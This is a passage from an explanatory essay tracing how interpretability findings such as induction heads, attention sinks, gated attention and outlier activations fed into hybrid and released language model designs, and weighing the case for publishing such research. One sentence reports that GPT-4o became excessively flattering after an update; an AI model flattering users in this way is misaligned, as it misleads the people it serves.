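H3 closed 88% of the gap between GSS and attention, which is good evidence that the tests measured something important. But H3's advantage over GSS nearly disappeared in the hybrid models that Fu and colleagues also built (last column), which mix attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory and need less compute. The H3 hybrid beat the pure transformer by a point. The GSS hybrid came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid, even though GSS alone had scored barely above chance on the induction test, so two layers of attention were enough to make up for almost everything that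 GSS lacked.

The larger models were hybrids too. With 2.7 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public collection of text, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer. On SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tests, a small H3 model without attention averaged 40.4% when given no examples, while the hybrid of that size averaged 53.9% and GPT-Neo 50.8%.

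### What the early tests missed

Two months after H3, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) proposed a layer meant to replace attention completely. Hyena alternates multiplication with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over earlier positions. H3 is a special case with two such steps. Poli and colleagues described their tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made associative recall harder, with texts of up to 131,000 tokens. At that length, Hyena scored 97.2%, while the best of the other attention-free designs they listed scored 2.3%. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters also came within 0.1 of a transformer's perplexity on the Pile, with about 18% less training computation.

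The match with transformers was less complete than it looked. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models under the same conditions and compared their predictions token by token. They identified tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair from earlier in the text, such as the surname after a second mention of "Tim". These were only 6.4% of tokens but accounted for 82% of the average performance gap between attention and convolutional models. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

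The earlier tests were too easy to reveal this. The model had to recall only one pair, always at the end, from a vocabulary of a few dozen tokens. In real text, a model may have to recall many pairs at unpredictable places. Arora and colleagues therefore introduced multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. After "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2", the model might be given A, C, F, E and B in turn and have to answer 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, attention solved this at a width of 64 numbers per token for every sequence length they tried. The convolutional models exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the length of the sequence.

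The convolution causes the difficulty because its weights depend only on how far back a position is, and training fixes them in advance. The first "Tim" may be 10 tokens back in one text and 700 in another, so the same weights must work for every distance. Attention avoids this by computing its weights from the text. Recurrent models with a fixed-size state, which include most state space models, have a related problem. Arora and colleagues proved that the state size they need grows with the number of pairs they must recall.

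This suggested that a model needs attention mainly for recall, and Arora and colleagues tested this directly. Their baseline, a simple convolutional model with about 360 million parameters, had a perplexity of 11.01 on the Pile, compared with 9.44 for a comparable transformer. Adding three attention layers that worked only on tokens that had already appeared in the text lowered the baseline's perplexity to 9.54. Applying attention to randomly chosen tokens instead raised it to 12.94. With three unrestricted attention layers, the hybrid reached 8.59, beating the transformer with 18% less computation.

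H3's designers found that hybrids worked well but couldn't say exactly why. The random-token control gives a much better reason to build them, since it shows that where the attention goes matters, not just the extra layers. It also suggests that layers that use less compute than attention don't have to match it at recall if the model keeps a few attention layers.

### A memory that can be corrected

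Most of the recent hybrids use a different kind of cheap layer, based on linear attention. This replaces the growing KV cache with a matrix S of fixed size. For each token the layer adds the product of value v and key k, and it reads the matrix with a query q:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output Sₜqₜ.

The matrix can keep only a limited number of pairs apart, so in a long text they start to interfere with each other. The layer also can't correct an entry. If the matrix holds the value 3 for a key and the text later gives 5 for the same key, the layer reads back 8.

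The delta rule fixes this by subtracting part of the old value before it writes the new one. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength. With β = 1 the layer in the example reads back 5, and with β = 0.5 it reads back 4. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined this with a second number, α, that shrinks the whole memory when the subject changes:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ.

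Here I is the identity matrix. The layer, called Gated DeltaNet, corrects single entries and keeps the rest when α is near 1, and clears everything when α is near 0. In one test, models with 1.3 billion parameters had to find a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. Gated DeltaNet succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for Mamba2, which can only shrink its whole memory, and 18.6% for the delta rule without forgetting. At twice the length, Gated DeltaNet's success rate fell to 29.6%. A better update rule for a fixed-size memory delays the loss of information but cannot prevent it, which is a strong argument for keeping some attention.

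The delta rule did not come from interpretability. Yang and colleagues trace it to 1960 work on adaptive circuits by Bernard Widrow and others, and its use in linear transformers to a 2021 paper. They say this use attracted little attention because training was slow. Each update depends on the memory left by the previous one, so a simple program must process the text one token at a time, which leaves most of a modern chip idle. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes an algorithm that removed this obstacle by processing many tokens together.

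Yang and colleagues were still in contact with researchers who had worked on recall tests. In the acknowledgements of *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, they thank Simran Arora, first author on *Zoology*, for discussions, and Michael Poli, first author on *Hyena Hierarchy*, for the results of a set of small synthetic tests. They also cite the recall gap as the main remaining weakness of linear transformers.

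### The saving in released models

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. The attention layers also have a gate, which has a separate history. Alibaba said that it chose Gated DeltaNet over Mamba2 and other options because it was better at in-context learning, and that the mixture did better than either kind of layer alone. The Qwen3.5 series kept the design in 2026, including in a model with nearly 400 billion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, uses the same ratio, but replaces Gated DeltaNet with a refinement of it that can forget different parts of the memory at different rates. Moonshot's tests of this layer included MQAR.

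Hybrid models are commercially appealing because they need less memory for long texts. The 32-layer transformer in the earlier example needs a KV cache of 13.1 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. If 24 of the layers switch to a fixed-size memory, only the other eight need a cache, which takes 3.3 gigabytes. If each of the 24 has 32 heads, each with a memory of 128 by 128 numbers, they add 25 megabytes in total, whatever the length of the text.

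| Length of text | Cache, all attention | Cache and fixed memory, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.13 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 13.1 GB | 3.3 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 131 GB | 32.8 GB |

A chip with 40 gigabytes of free memory could therefore serve 12 users with texts of 100,000 tokens instead of three. The memory saving approaches 75% on long texts but can't exceed it, because the remaining attention layers still store every token. Memory use therefore still grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the attention layers' computation still grows with the square of the length.

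### How much credit the finding deserves

The papers differ in what they say about the source of their ideas.

| Work | Source it gives for its ideas | Recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues (H3) | Interpretability informed the design and the choice of tests | Induction and associative recall |
| Poli and colleagues (Hyena) | Interpretability, as the basis of the tests | Associative recall in very long texts |
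| Arora and colleagues (*Zoology*) | Interpretability, among other work | MQAR |
| Yang and colleagues (Gated DeltaNet) | Research on the delta rule from 1960 and 2021 | Facts hidden in long texts |
| Kimi Linear | Gated DeltaNet | MQAR |

H3 is the clearest case because its designers name the finding as an influence, and two identifiable parts of the layer, the shift and the multiplications, follow from the tests. Swapping the H3 layer for GSS raises perplexity from 21.0 to 24.0, although this isn't a clean ablation because the two layers differ in several ways. In a hybrid, the same swap raises perplexity by only 0.2. So the finding mattered most to models without any attention, which the leading developers did not adopt.

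The explicit credit also comes from one group of researchers. Christopher Ré of Stanford co-wrote the H3, Hyena and *Zoology* papers, and several of his colleagues worked on more than one. The three acknowledgements are better evidence that interpretability influenced this productive group than that it influenced the field on three independent occasions.

On a rival account, induction heads contributed almost nothing to hybrid models. Associative recall came from psychological models of human memory, and researchers have studied it since at least 1969. John Hopfield designed a well-known network for it in 1982. In the 2010s, researchers compared recurrent networks using tests very like the one in the H3 paper, and Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for the task. They also write that combining state space models with attention was "not new", since the designers of GSS had already tried it.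 The delta rule is older still, and the obstacle to using it was the lack of a fast training algorithm. Every company whose models handle long texts also has a reason to want a smaller cache.

Even the most specific link to induction heads has another possible explanation. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear both apply short convolutions to their queries, keys and values, which let a key carry information about the tokens just before it, as the shift in H3 does. This technique could come from research on induction heads or from *Primer*, which David So and colleagues at Google published in 2021. In *Primer*, an automated search for better transformers arrived at short convolutions in the same three places without using any theory of what they were for.

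The rival account goes too far. Researchers could have used dozens of tests besides the old recall tests, and most would have revealed little about language. Olsson and colleagues gave a reason to think that recall tests measured something transformers depend on, and H3's results supported them. That probably saved the Stanford group some time, but it is less likely that hybrids would have arrived much later without it. The most informative step in this history was the discovery that 6.4% of tokens explained most of the gap, which came from comparing models' predictions and didn't require looking inside a model. On this evidence, research on induction heads deserves substantial credit for H3, some for the tests that designers now use, and little for the delta rule or the decision to keep a few attention layers.

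### Whether the advance lasted

H3 worried some safety researchers as soon as it appeared. Lawrence Chan later recalled that their reaction on Twitter had led to his discussion with Marius Hobbhahn about whether to publish interpretability research. In 2023 a forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. Its author thought H3 and Hyena were unlikely to bring powerful AI much closer or to become the leading architecture. Even so, the example made the author take more seriously the idea that this danger was a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. But the author considered publication extremely valuable for scientific progress, and was unsure whether it was worth the risk.

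The post quotes a statement that Hyena "would not have been possible" without research on the mechanisms of transformers, among other things. The paper's April 2023 version does not have that sentence in its acknowledgements and makes the more limited claim about the tests.

Chan replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. He wrote that other designers had credited interpretability before, but as far as he knew their work had not contributed to state-of-the-art models or led to any real advances, especially ones that persisted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat structure built in by hand. Participants named a few exceptions, including attention and the residual connections that let each layer add to the vector it receives. Chan still allowed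 that a single success could have a very large effect.

Chan's judgement of H3 and Hyena has held up well. Neither layer became standard in large language models, and *Zoology* showed within the year that Hyena had a serious weakness. His broader claim looks weaker now. Qwen3.5 shows that a company can build a competitive model of nearly 400 billion parameters with a fixed-size memory in most of its layers, and the research that led to it used tests inspired by induction heads. Chan could still be right about the whole line of work if those tests made no real difference to the result, but that is a claim about what caused the result and no longer about scale.

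MiniMax, another Chinese company, used a simpler form of linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its M1 model, but returned to full attention for M2 in October 2025 after finding that its hybrids did worse on multi-step reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the most capable systems use hybrid designs.

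## Attention sinks, outlier values and retrieval heads in models people use

Research on attention sinks reached customers more directly than research on induction heads, which influenced released models only through several intermediate designs. In 2023, researchers noticed that language models direct much of their attention to tokens with no useful content, and they used this to run existing models on very long texts without retraining them. OpenAI, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have since changed the attention formula in some of their models. Almost everyone involved wanted cheaper or better models, so whether their work counts as a capability gain from interpretability depends on how one defines interpretability.

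### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Softmax weights must add up to one, so an attention head can't simply return nothing. Suppose a head compares its query with three tokens and none matches, so each scores −3. Because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, each token gets a third of the weight, as it would if all three had scored +3. The head then adds the average of three irrelevant values to the model's running total.

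Adding a fourth entry with a score of 0 and a value of zero changes the sum that softmax divides by to 1 + 3e⁻³, or 1.149. Each of the three tokens then gets e⁻³/1.149, about 4.3%, and the fourth entry gets the other 87%. Because that entry contributes nothing, the head's output falls to 13% of its previous size.

Transformers learn to use an ordinary token in this way, usually the first one in the text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They suggest that the first token takes this role because more positions can attend to it than to any other token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads of widely used models.

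### Keeping the first four tokens

A chatbot that runs all day can't keep an ever-growing KV cache. A sliding window limits the cache to the most recent tokens, but Xiao and colleagues found that this fails as soon as the first tokens leave the window. They measured the perplexity of Meta's Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, with a 1,024-token cache.

| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
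| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the position of these tokens matters more than their meaning. The three-token example shows why losing them is so harmful. Without the fourth entry, the weight on each irrelevant token rises from 4.3% to 33%, and the head's unwanted output becomes nearly eight times as large. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B, a model of similar size.

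The remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a sliding window of the most recent ones, and numbers positions by their place in the cache instead of in the text. With this method, models ran stably on texts of four million tokens. When Xiao and colleagues fed Llama-2-70B-Chat a continuous stream of science questions, it answered 91.4% of the easier ones correctly with StreamingLLM and 0.1% with a plain window.

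StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as the alternative, which was very slow because it rebuilt the entire window for every new token. The alternative's computation per token grew with the square of the window's length, while StreamingLLM's grew in proportion to it. Xiao and colleagues chose this comparison because the alternative was the only other method that gave acceptable results. A plain sliding window is about as fast as StreamingLLM, but the model doesn't work with it. StreamingLLM also doesn't increase how much text a model can use at once. Once the first chapter of a book has left the window, the model can't answer questions about it.

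Xiao and colleagues list NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face Transformers, MLC LLM and an Intel library among the serving software that adopted the method. The method was still current in August 2026, when *Sliding-window beats linear attention* presented it as the way to keep sliding windows from collapsing and noted that the main alternative, a learned sink, requires further training.

### A sink built into the formula

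If models need a sink, a developer can supply one. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the sum that softmax divides by, which he called "off-by-one" attention. This is the same as the fourth entry in the example. A more flexible version lets each head learn a number b, so that the weight on token j becomes

exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ)),

where the s are the scores. Setting b to 0 gives Miller's formula.

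Xiao and colleagues tested related ideas in models with 160 million parameters. Miller's version helped, but the model still needed several of the first tokens in its cache. When they put a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text, the model needed to keep only that one.

OpenAI used the learned number in gpt-oss, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares it to off-by-one attention and attention sinks, and explains that it lets a head give no attention to any token. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds only 2,304 numbers to a model of 117 billion parameters. It may matter most in the half of the layers that attend only to the latest 128 tokens, because their heads can't attend to the first token in a long text.

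The clearest test is in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi copied OpenAI's formula and compared four versions of a model with 32 billion parameters. In one version, every layer could attend to the whole text. In the other three, some layers could attend only to a short window, which was 128 tokens in two versions and 512 in the third. The table leaves out the 512-token version and gives scores on tests of knowledge (MMLU and TriviaQA), reasoning (BBH) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH).

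| Version | MMLU | TriviaQA | BBH | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in every layer | 57.3 | 53.2 | 54.7 | 34.2 | 9.5 |
| Mixture, no sink | 54.9 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 36.9 | 8.9 |
| Mixture, learned sink | 58.3 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 36.9 | 10.3 |

The sink recovered the performance lost to short windows on four of the five benchmarks and made no difference on GSM8K. This let Xiaomi use short windows in 39 of the 48 layers of the released model, MiMo-V2-Flash, which cuts the cache for long texts nearly sixfold. The case meets all four tests for causal credit: Xiaomi names the finding, the element is easy to identify, removing it hurts performance, and the model reached users. The credit should still be modest, because at least three groups had noticed the underlying problem by the end of 2023.

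Other developers have had mixed results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses what it calls the "trick" of the attention sink and credits both OpenAI and Xiao. At a million tokens, DeepSeek's model needs only about 2% of the cache that a common design needs, but nearly all of that saving comes from compressing the cache. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that MiniMax tried OpenAI's formula and left it out because it brought no consistent improvement and the first token remained the main sink in some heads. *InfiX-V1* (2026) adopted the formula, but replacing three-quarters of the full-attention layers with short-window layers still made the model worse. Giving the short-window layers more key and value heads closed most of the gap.

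Despite its learned sink, gpt-oss still uses the first token as a sink, particularly in its middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) offers a possible reason: the learned sink absorbs attention but has no value vector, so the model may still use the first token to add a constant to a head's output. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when GPT-2 had a sink with its own key and value, that sink took most of the attention. But in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), small models performed about equally well with and without such additions, which suggests that the benefit Xiaomi found depends on the short windows.

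### The gate in Qwen and Kimi models

Alibaba's Qwen team gave heads a different way to contribute nothing. They multiply each head's output Y by a gate, which the model computes from the vector X at the current token:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW).

Here W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function, which returns numbers between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, no matter which tokens it attends to.

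A learned sink turns out to be a restricted form of gate. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) contains a short proof that adding exp(b) to the sum is the same as multiplying the ordinary softmax weights by

σ(log Σₖ exp(sₖ) − b).

In the three-token example, this equals σ(−1.90), or 0.13, and multiplying it by a third gives the same 4.3% as before. The learned sink closes when all the scores are low, while Qwen's gate can use any information the model has about the current token.

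In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants. In their main experiments, they trained each version of a 15-billion-parameter model, with about 2.5 billion parameters active per token, on 400 billion tokens. The table shows some of the results, and its third column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Version | Attention on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU |
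|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| Gate for each number in the output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| Same gate for all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 | 60.1 |
| Gate on the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 | 59.0 |
| Gate that can't fall below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1 |

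A single gate per head gives most of the gain and adds only 1.6 million parameters. Adding 201 million parameters as extra query heads instead lowered perplexity only to 5.953. Gating also made training more stable. In one test at a high learning rate, the ungated model failed to train, while the gated model did better than either version had at a lower rate.

But removing the sink explains only part of the improvement. The gate that can't fall below 0.5 left the sink almost untouched and still achieved 48% of the best gate's reduction in perplexity. Normalising each head's output, with no gate, achieved 68%. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the extra non-linearity this places between two matrices that would otherwise act as one. They report noticing the gate's value through an ablation, and the analysis of sinks helped to explain it. When they tested an older design that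 used gates to choose between attention heads, most of the improvement remained even with nothing left to choose between.

The absence of sinks may matter more for long texts. After training on texts of 32,000 tokens, the two versions scored 79.8 and 79.5 on RULER, a set of long-text tests. When Qiu and colleagues extended both to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that the ungated model's sinks don't adapt to the change in how it represents positions, but they have no theory to support this.

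The conference version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* reports that Qwen3-Next uses the gate. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 also has it, in the quarter of its layers that use full attention. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, lists 69 layers with a fixed-size memory and 24 with gated attention. Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, replaced those 24 layers with a sparse form of attention but kept the gate.

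Independent tests have had more mixed results. *LT2* (2026) found that the gate gave a small but consistent improvement in models with 1.3 billion parameters that pass a text through the same layers several times. The *InfiX-V1* team saw no obvious advantage over adding key and value heads, perhaps because a learned sink already has some of the same effect as the gate. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) could not reproduce the effect on sinks in models with about a million parameters, which are probably too small to settle the question. They also note that Moonshot reports Kimi K3's test scores at a million tokens but not which tokens the model attends to.

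### Outlier values and low-precision arithmetic

The large activations in the table are a practical problem for quantisation, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer bits. A common 8-bit format stores each number as a whole number between −127 and 127, multiplied by a step that the whole vector shares and that its largest number determines. If the largest number is 1,053, the step is 8.3 and everything smaller than about 4.1 rounds to zero. A largest number of 94 gives a step of 0.74, so a value of 1 rounds to 0.74.

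Sinks help produce these outliers. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so a head must score the sink much higher than the other tokens to give them almost no weight. For the other tokens to share 0.1% of the weight, the sink's score must exceed theirs by about 8 if there are three of them and by about 18 if there are 100,000. In Qiu and colleagues' models, an MLP in an early layer wrote very large values into the residual stream, which carried them through the later layers.

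Engineers first worked around the outliers. LLM.int8(), a method from 2022, keeps the few dimensions that contain outliers at 16 bits and stores the rest at 8. SmoothQuant, which Xiao helped develop before he studied sinks, shrinks the large activations and enlarges the matching weights by the same factor. An activation of 100 and a weight of 0.02 become 10 and 0.2, which have the same product but are easier to store. Both methods rely on a discovery about the model's internals, that outliers keep appearing in the same dimensions, but they require almost no explanation of why this happens.

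In *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Yelysei Bondarenko, Markus Nagel and Tijmen Blankevoort investigated the cause of the outlier values. They concluded that the outliers arise when attention heads learn to do nothing, and proposed two easier ways for heads to do this. One was a gate much like Qwen's. The other, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess. With a range from −0.03 to 1, a weight of 0.02 becomes −0.009 and is then cut to exactly 0, so the head can ignore a token without extreme scores. Su and colleagues report that models trained this way could store all their activations in 8 bits without further effort. They also describe a model in which Miller's formula cut attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3% and made 4-bit storage workable.

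This is the strongest case of an explanation leading to a design, since an account of what the heads were doing led to the gate two years before the Qwen team tested it at scale. The gate's main limitation is that developers have to train the model from scratch. They can apply the workarounds to any finished model, which is a large advantage because training is so expensive.

Low-precision storage in a released model is weak evidence that research on sinks made that storage possible. The 4-bit numbers in gpt-oss are MLP weights, not activations. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of its cache in 8 bits, which nearly halves the memory the cache needs, but its developers normalise keys and values separately and do not credit the learned sink for the 8-bit storage. Outliers can also shrink while a sink remains. The gate on the values, in the table above, reduced the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7%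 of attention on the first token.

### Retrieval heads

StreamingLLM discards the middle of a text for every head, including the heads that use it. A retrieval head finds relevant information far back in the text and brings it forward, as an induction head does. Other heads attend almost entirely to sinks and recent tokens. *DuoAttention* (2024) therefore keeps the full cache for retrieval heads and a StreamingLLM cache for the others, which it calls streaming heads.

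The memory saved depends on how many heads are retrieval heads. The 32-layer transformer in the earlier examples needs a cache of 13.1 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. If half of its heads are retrieval heads and each of the others keeps 1,024 tokens, the cache shrinks to 6.6 gigabytes, or to 3.4 gigabytes if a quarter are. StreamingLLM would need 0.13 gigabytes, but no head could recover anything from the middle of the text.

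Shrinking the cache for heads that don't retrieve saves less memory when heads share keys and values. In gpt-oss, for example, each set of keys and values serves eight query heads, and the model must keep the full set if even one of them retrieves. If one head in eight were a retrieval head, the cache could shrink by almost 88% with the retrieval heads grouped together, but not at all with them spread evenly across the sets.

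By 2026 several developers were building a similar division into whole layers. Only nine of the 48 layers in Xiaomi's design have full attention and can retrieve from anywhere in the text. On MRCR, a test of finding details in long conversations, the 32-billion-parameter model surprisingly scored higher with a window of 128 tokens (34.4) than with a window of 512 (19.6) or with full attention everywhere (32.5). Xiaomi suspects that a very short window forces a cleaner separation between local and long-range work. Dividing the layers this way fits what researchers know about retrieval heads but draws little on that research. OpenAI traces the alternating layers in gpt-oss to GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

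### Whether this counts as interpretability

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, responds to people who say that the field has produced no major improvements in AI. He cites H3 and other cases, then argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. His example is the long study of attention, including outlier values and sinks. He concedes that such analysis may be informal and may rely on intuition and trial and error, but considers it "still interpretability work". He argues that people who see interpretability as only analysis, separate from improving a model, define the field too narrowly.

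Sceptics can reasonably answer that if interpretability includes any analysis that guides an improvement, it is bound to have produced most improvements, and the claim no longer distinguishes the field from careful engineering. Potts's definition is useful for defending the field's intellectual value, but much less useful for deciding whether safety researchers should publish.

The stricter definition that Barez and colleagues use requires experiments on a model's internals, but it excludes fewer of these cases than one might expect. Xiao and colleagues met this requirement by replacing the first tokens in the cache with line breaks. Gated attention fits the definition less clearly, because the explanation came largely after the design. The purpose of the research, however, excludes all of these cases.

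| Condition for counting a gain | Cases that meet it |
|---|---|
| Somebody studied the model's internals | StreamingLLM, learned sinks, gated attention, quantisation methods built around outliers, DuoAttention |
| An experiment on the internals established a cause, and the design followed from it | StreamingLLM, learned sinks and clipped softmax; DuoAttention arguably; gated attention only in part |
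| The original research aimed at safety | None |

None of these gains is a capabilities externality under the last condition, because nobody drew them from work done for safety. The closest connection is that Qiu and colleagues cite the Anthropic study of induction heads, among other evidence, that different heads do different things. StreamingLLM and the learned sink would almost certainly exist even if safety researchers had kept all their work private.

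These cases show that even a rough understanding of a model's internals can make it cheaper to run. The gain was useful but limited, and it required only a shallow understanding, not the deep one that Bushnaq argued would be dangerous. Su and colleagues date the practical use of sinks from 2023, the serious study of their causes from 2024 and most attempts to remove them from 2025. The speed of rediscovery favours publication. Commercially minded researchers found the main facts about sinks several times within a year, so a safety researcher who had found them first and kept quiet would have delayed very little.

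Potts is less confident about the benefits to safety. In 2025 he wrote that he still had no success story to point to. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became excessively flattering after an update. As far as the public knows, people discovered the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without using mechanistic analysis.

### What released models leave out

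Released models are an incomplete sample. OpenAI described the attention sink in gpt-oss because it published that model's weights, but this doesn't show whether its leading models have one. Companies that keep their designs private may have found larger gains from studying model internals, or may have tried these methods and dropped them. Any public count of models that use these methods is therefore a minimum, and is little help in estimating the total benefit.

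Counting the models that use a method also overstates the independent evidence for it. Xiaomi, DeepSeek and InfiX all took their formula from gpt-oss or credited it, so their models partly reflect OpenAI's decision. Developers who reject a method have less reason to write about it, and MiniMax's account of its failed test is unusual. A new model also typically differs from its predecessor in data, size and training as well as attention, so when Kimi K3 does better than an earlier Kimi model, we can't tell how much the gate contributed. Measuring that requires training or modifying two models so that they differ only in the gate.

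## Controlled tests of interpretability methods that raise performance

Researchers have run many controlled experiments with interpretability methods, comparing a model with a copy that differs only in the technique under test. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 200 papers on using mechanistic interpretability to change models, and groups the uses by whether they improve alignment, capability or efficiency.

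A developer would adopt a technique only if it beat both the unmodified model and the easiest ordinary way of getting the same result, which is sometimes just a change of settings. It also matters whether the technique adds an ability or brings out one the model already had. Bringing out existing abilities can be just as useful, but the gains are limited by what the model can already do.

### Editing the weights of a small Qwen model

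The most widely reported result appeared on 2 November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by changing its weights directly, with no training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. The table gives the results on competition mathematics (MATH-500), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval), which Franzen (2026) took from the team's documentation for *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*.

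| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. The team ran Qwen in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering. It usually got stuck repeating itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit.

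*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) uses the team's full published logs to retrace how Astra found the edit. Astra could run Python code on the weights and had 50 forward passes, each of which ran Qwen on a batch of problems or texts. It wrote four pairs of short texts, one with productive reasoning and the other with the same reasoning going in circles. It then computed a steering vector in the usual way from Qwen's activations on the two groups of texts at one layer, and scaled it to length 1. The resulting vector u is a direction in which the residual stream moves when Qwen loops.

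The output of an MLP is a weighted sum of the columns of its last weight matrix. For a column w, the product uᵀw measures how strongly that column pushes the model towards looping. Astra replaced each column it edited with

w − α(uᵀw)u.

Suppose uᵀw is 0.2. With α = 1 it becomes 0, and the column no longer affects looping. With α = 6 it becomes −1, so the column pushes away from looping five times as hard as it originally pushed towards looping. Astra tried several versions on practice problems, editing layers 15 and 19.

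| Columns edited in each layer | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | about 9% |
| all | 1 | 33% |
| all | 2 | 43% |
| all | 3 | 48% |
| the 64 that wrote most of u | 6 | 55% |

As a control, Astra tried an edit along a random direction instead of u, and this edit reached only 12.5%. The gain therefore depended on the right direction and did not come from just disturbing the layers. The final edit covered 64 columns of 1,024 numbers in each of two layers, or 131,072 weights.

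Astra found the direction in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength. Barry replaced that second search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a list of linear constraints. Any edit of this kind adds an amount v·h of the direction u at each token, where h is the MLP's internal activation and v contains one number per column. The program looks for the v with the smallest total size that satisfies, as nearly as possible,

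v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens, and |v·h| ≤ ε on productive ones.

The first condition requires a push of at least δ away from looping, and the second keeps normal reasoning almost unchanged. With Astra's direction, this edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500. Astra's own edit scored 50.9% in the same test and changed eight times as many weights. Barry also computed a direction from Qwen's answers, which he labeled with a simple detector of repeated text. That version scored 47.8% and needed no language model except for the choice of layers, which he took from Astra.

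Astra, an AI system, repaired Qwen with a technique that people already use. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, compares the edit to the way people remove refusals from open models, and argues that a competent researcher would have done the same. The original announcement made this easy to miss. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra identified small game-playing networks by reading their raw weights, but repaired Qwen by writing programs and running the model. Interpretability deserves much of the credit for the repair, because the edit consists of little more than a direction found by comparing activations.

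### Whether the edit added ability

Takehi and colleagues write that fixing loops lets a model finish answers it could already work out, and that this differs from making it better at mathematics. Their other results support this. Astra also tried to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which seldom loops, and raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. When Astra had a budget of 10 or 25 forward passes instead of 50, its edits to Qwen left about 87% of answers running to the limit, and Qwen scored 12.3% and 14.1% respectively.

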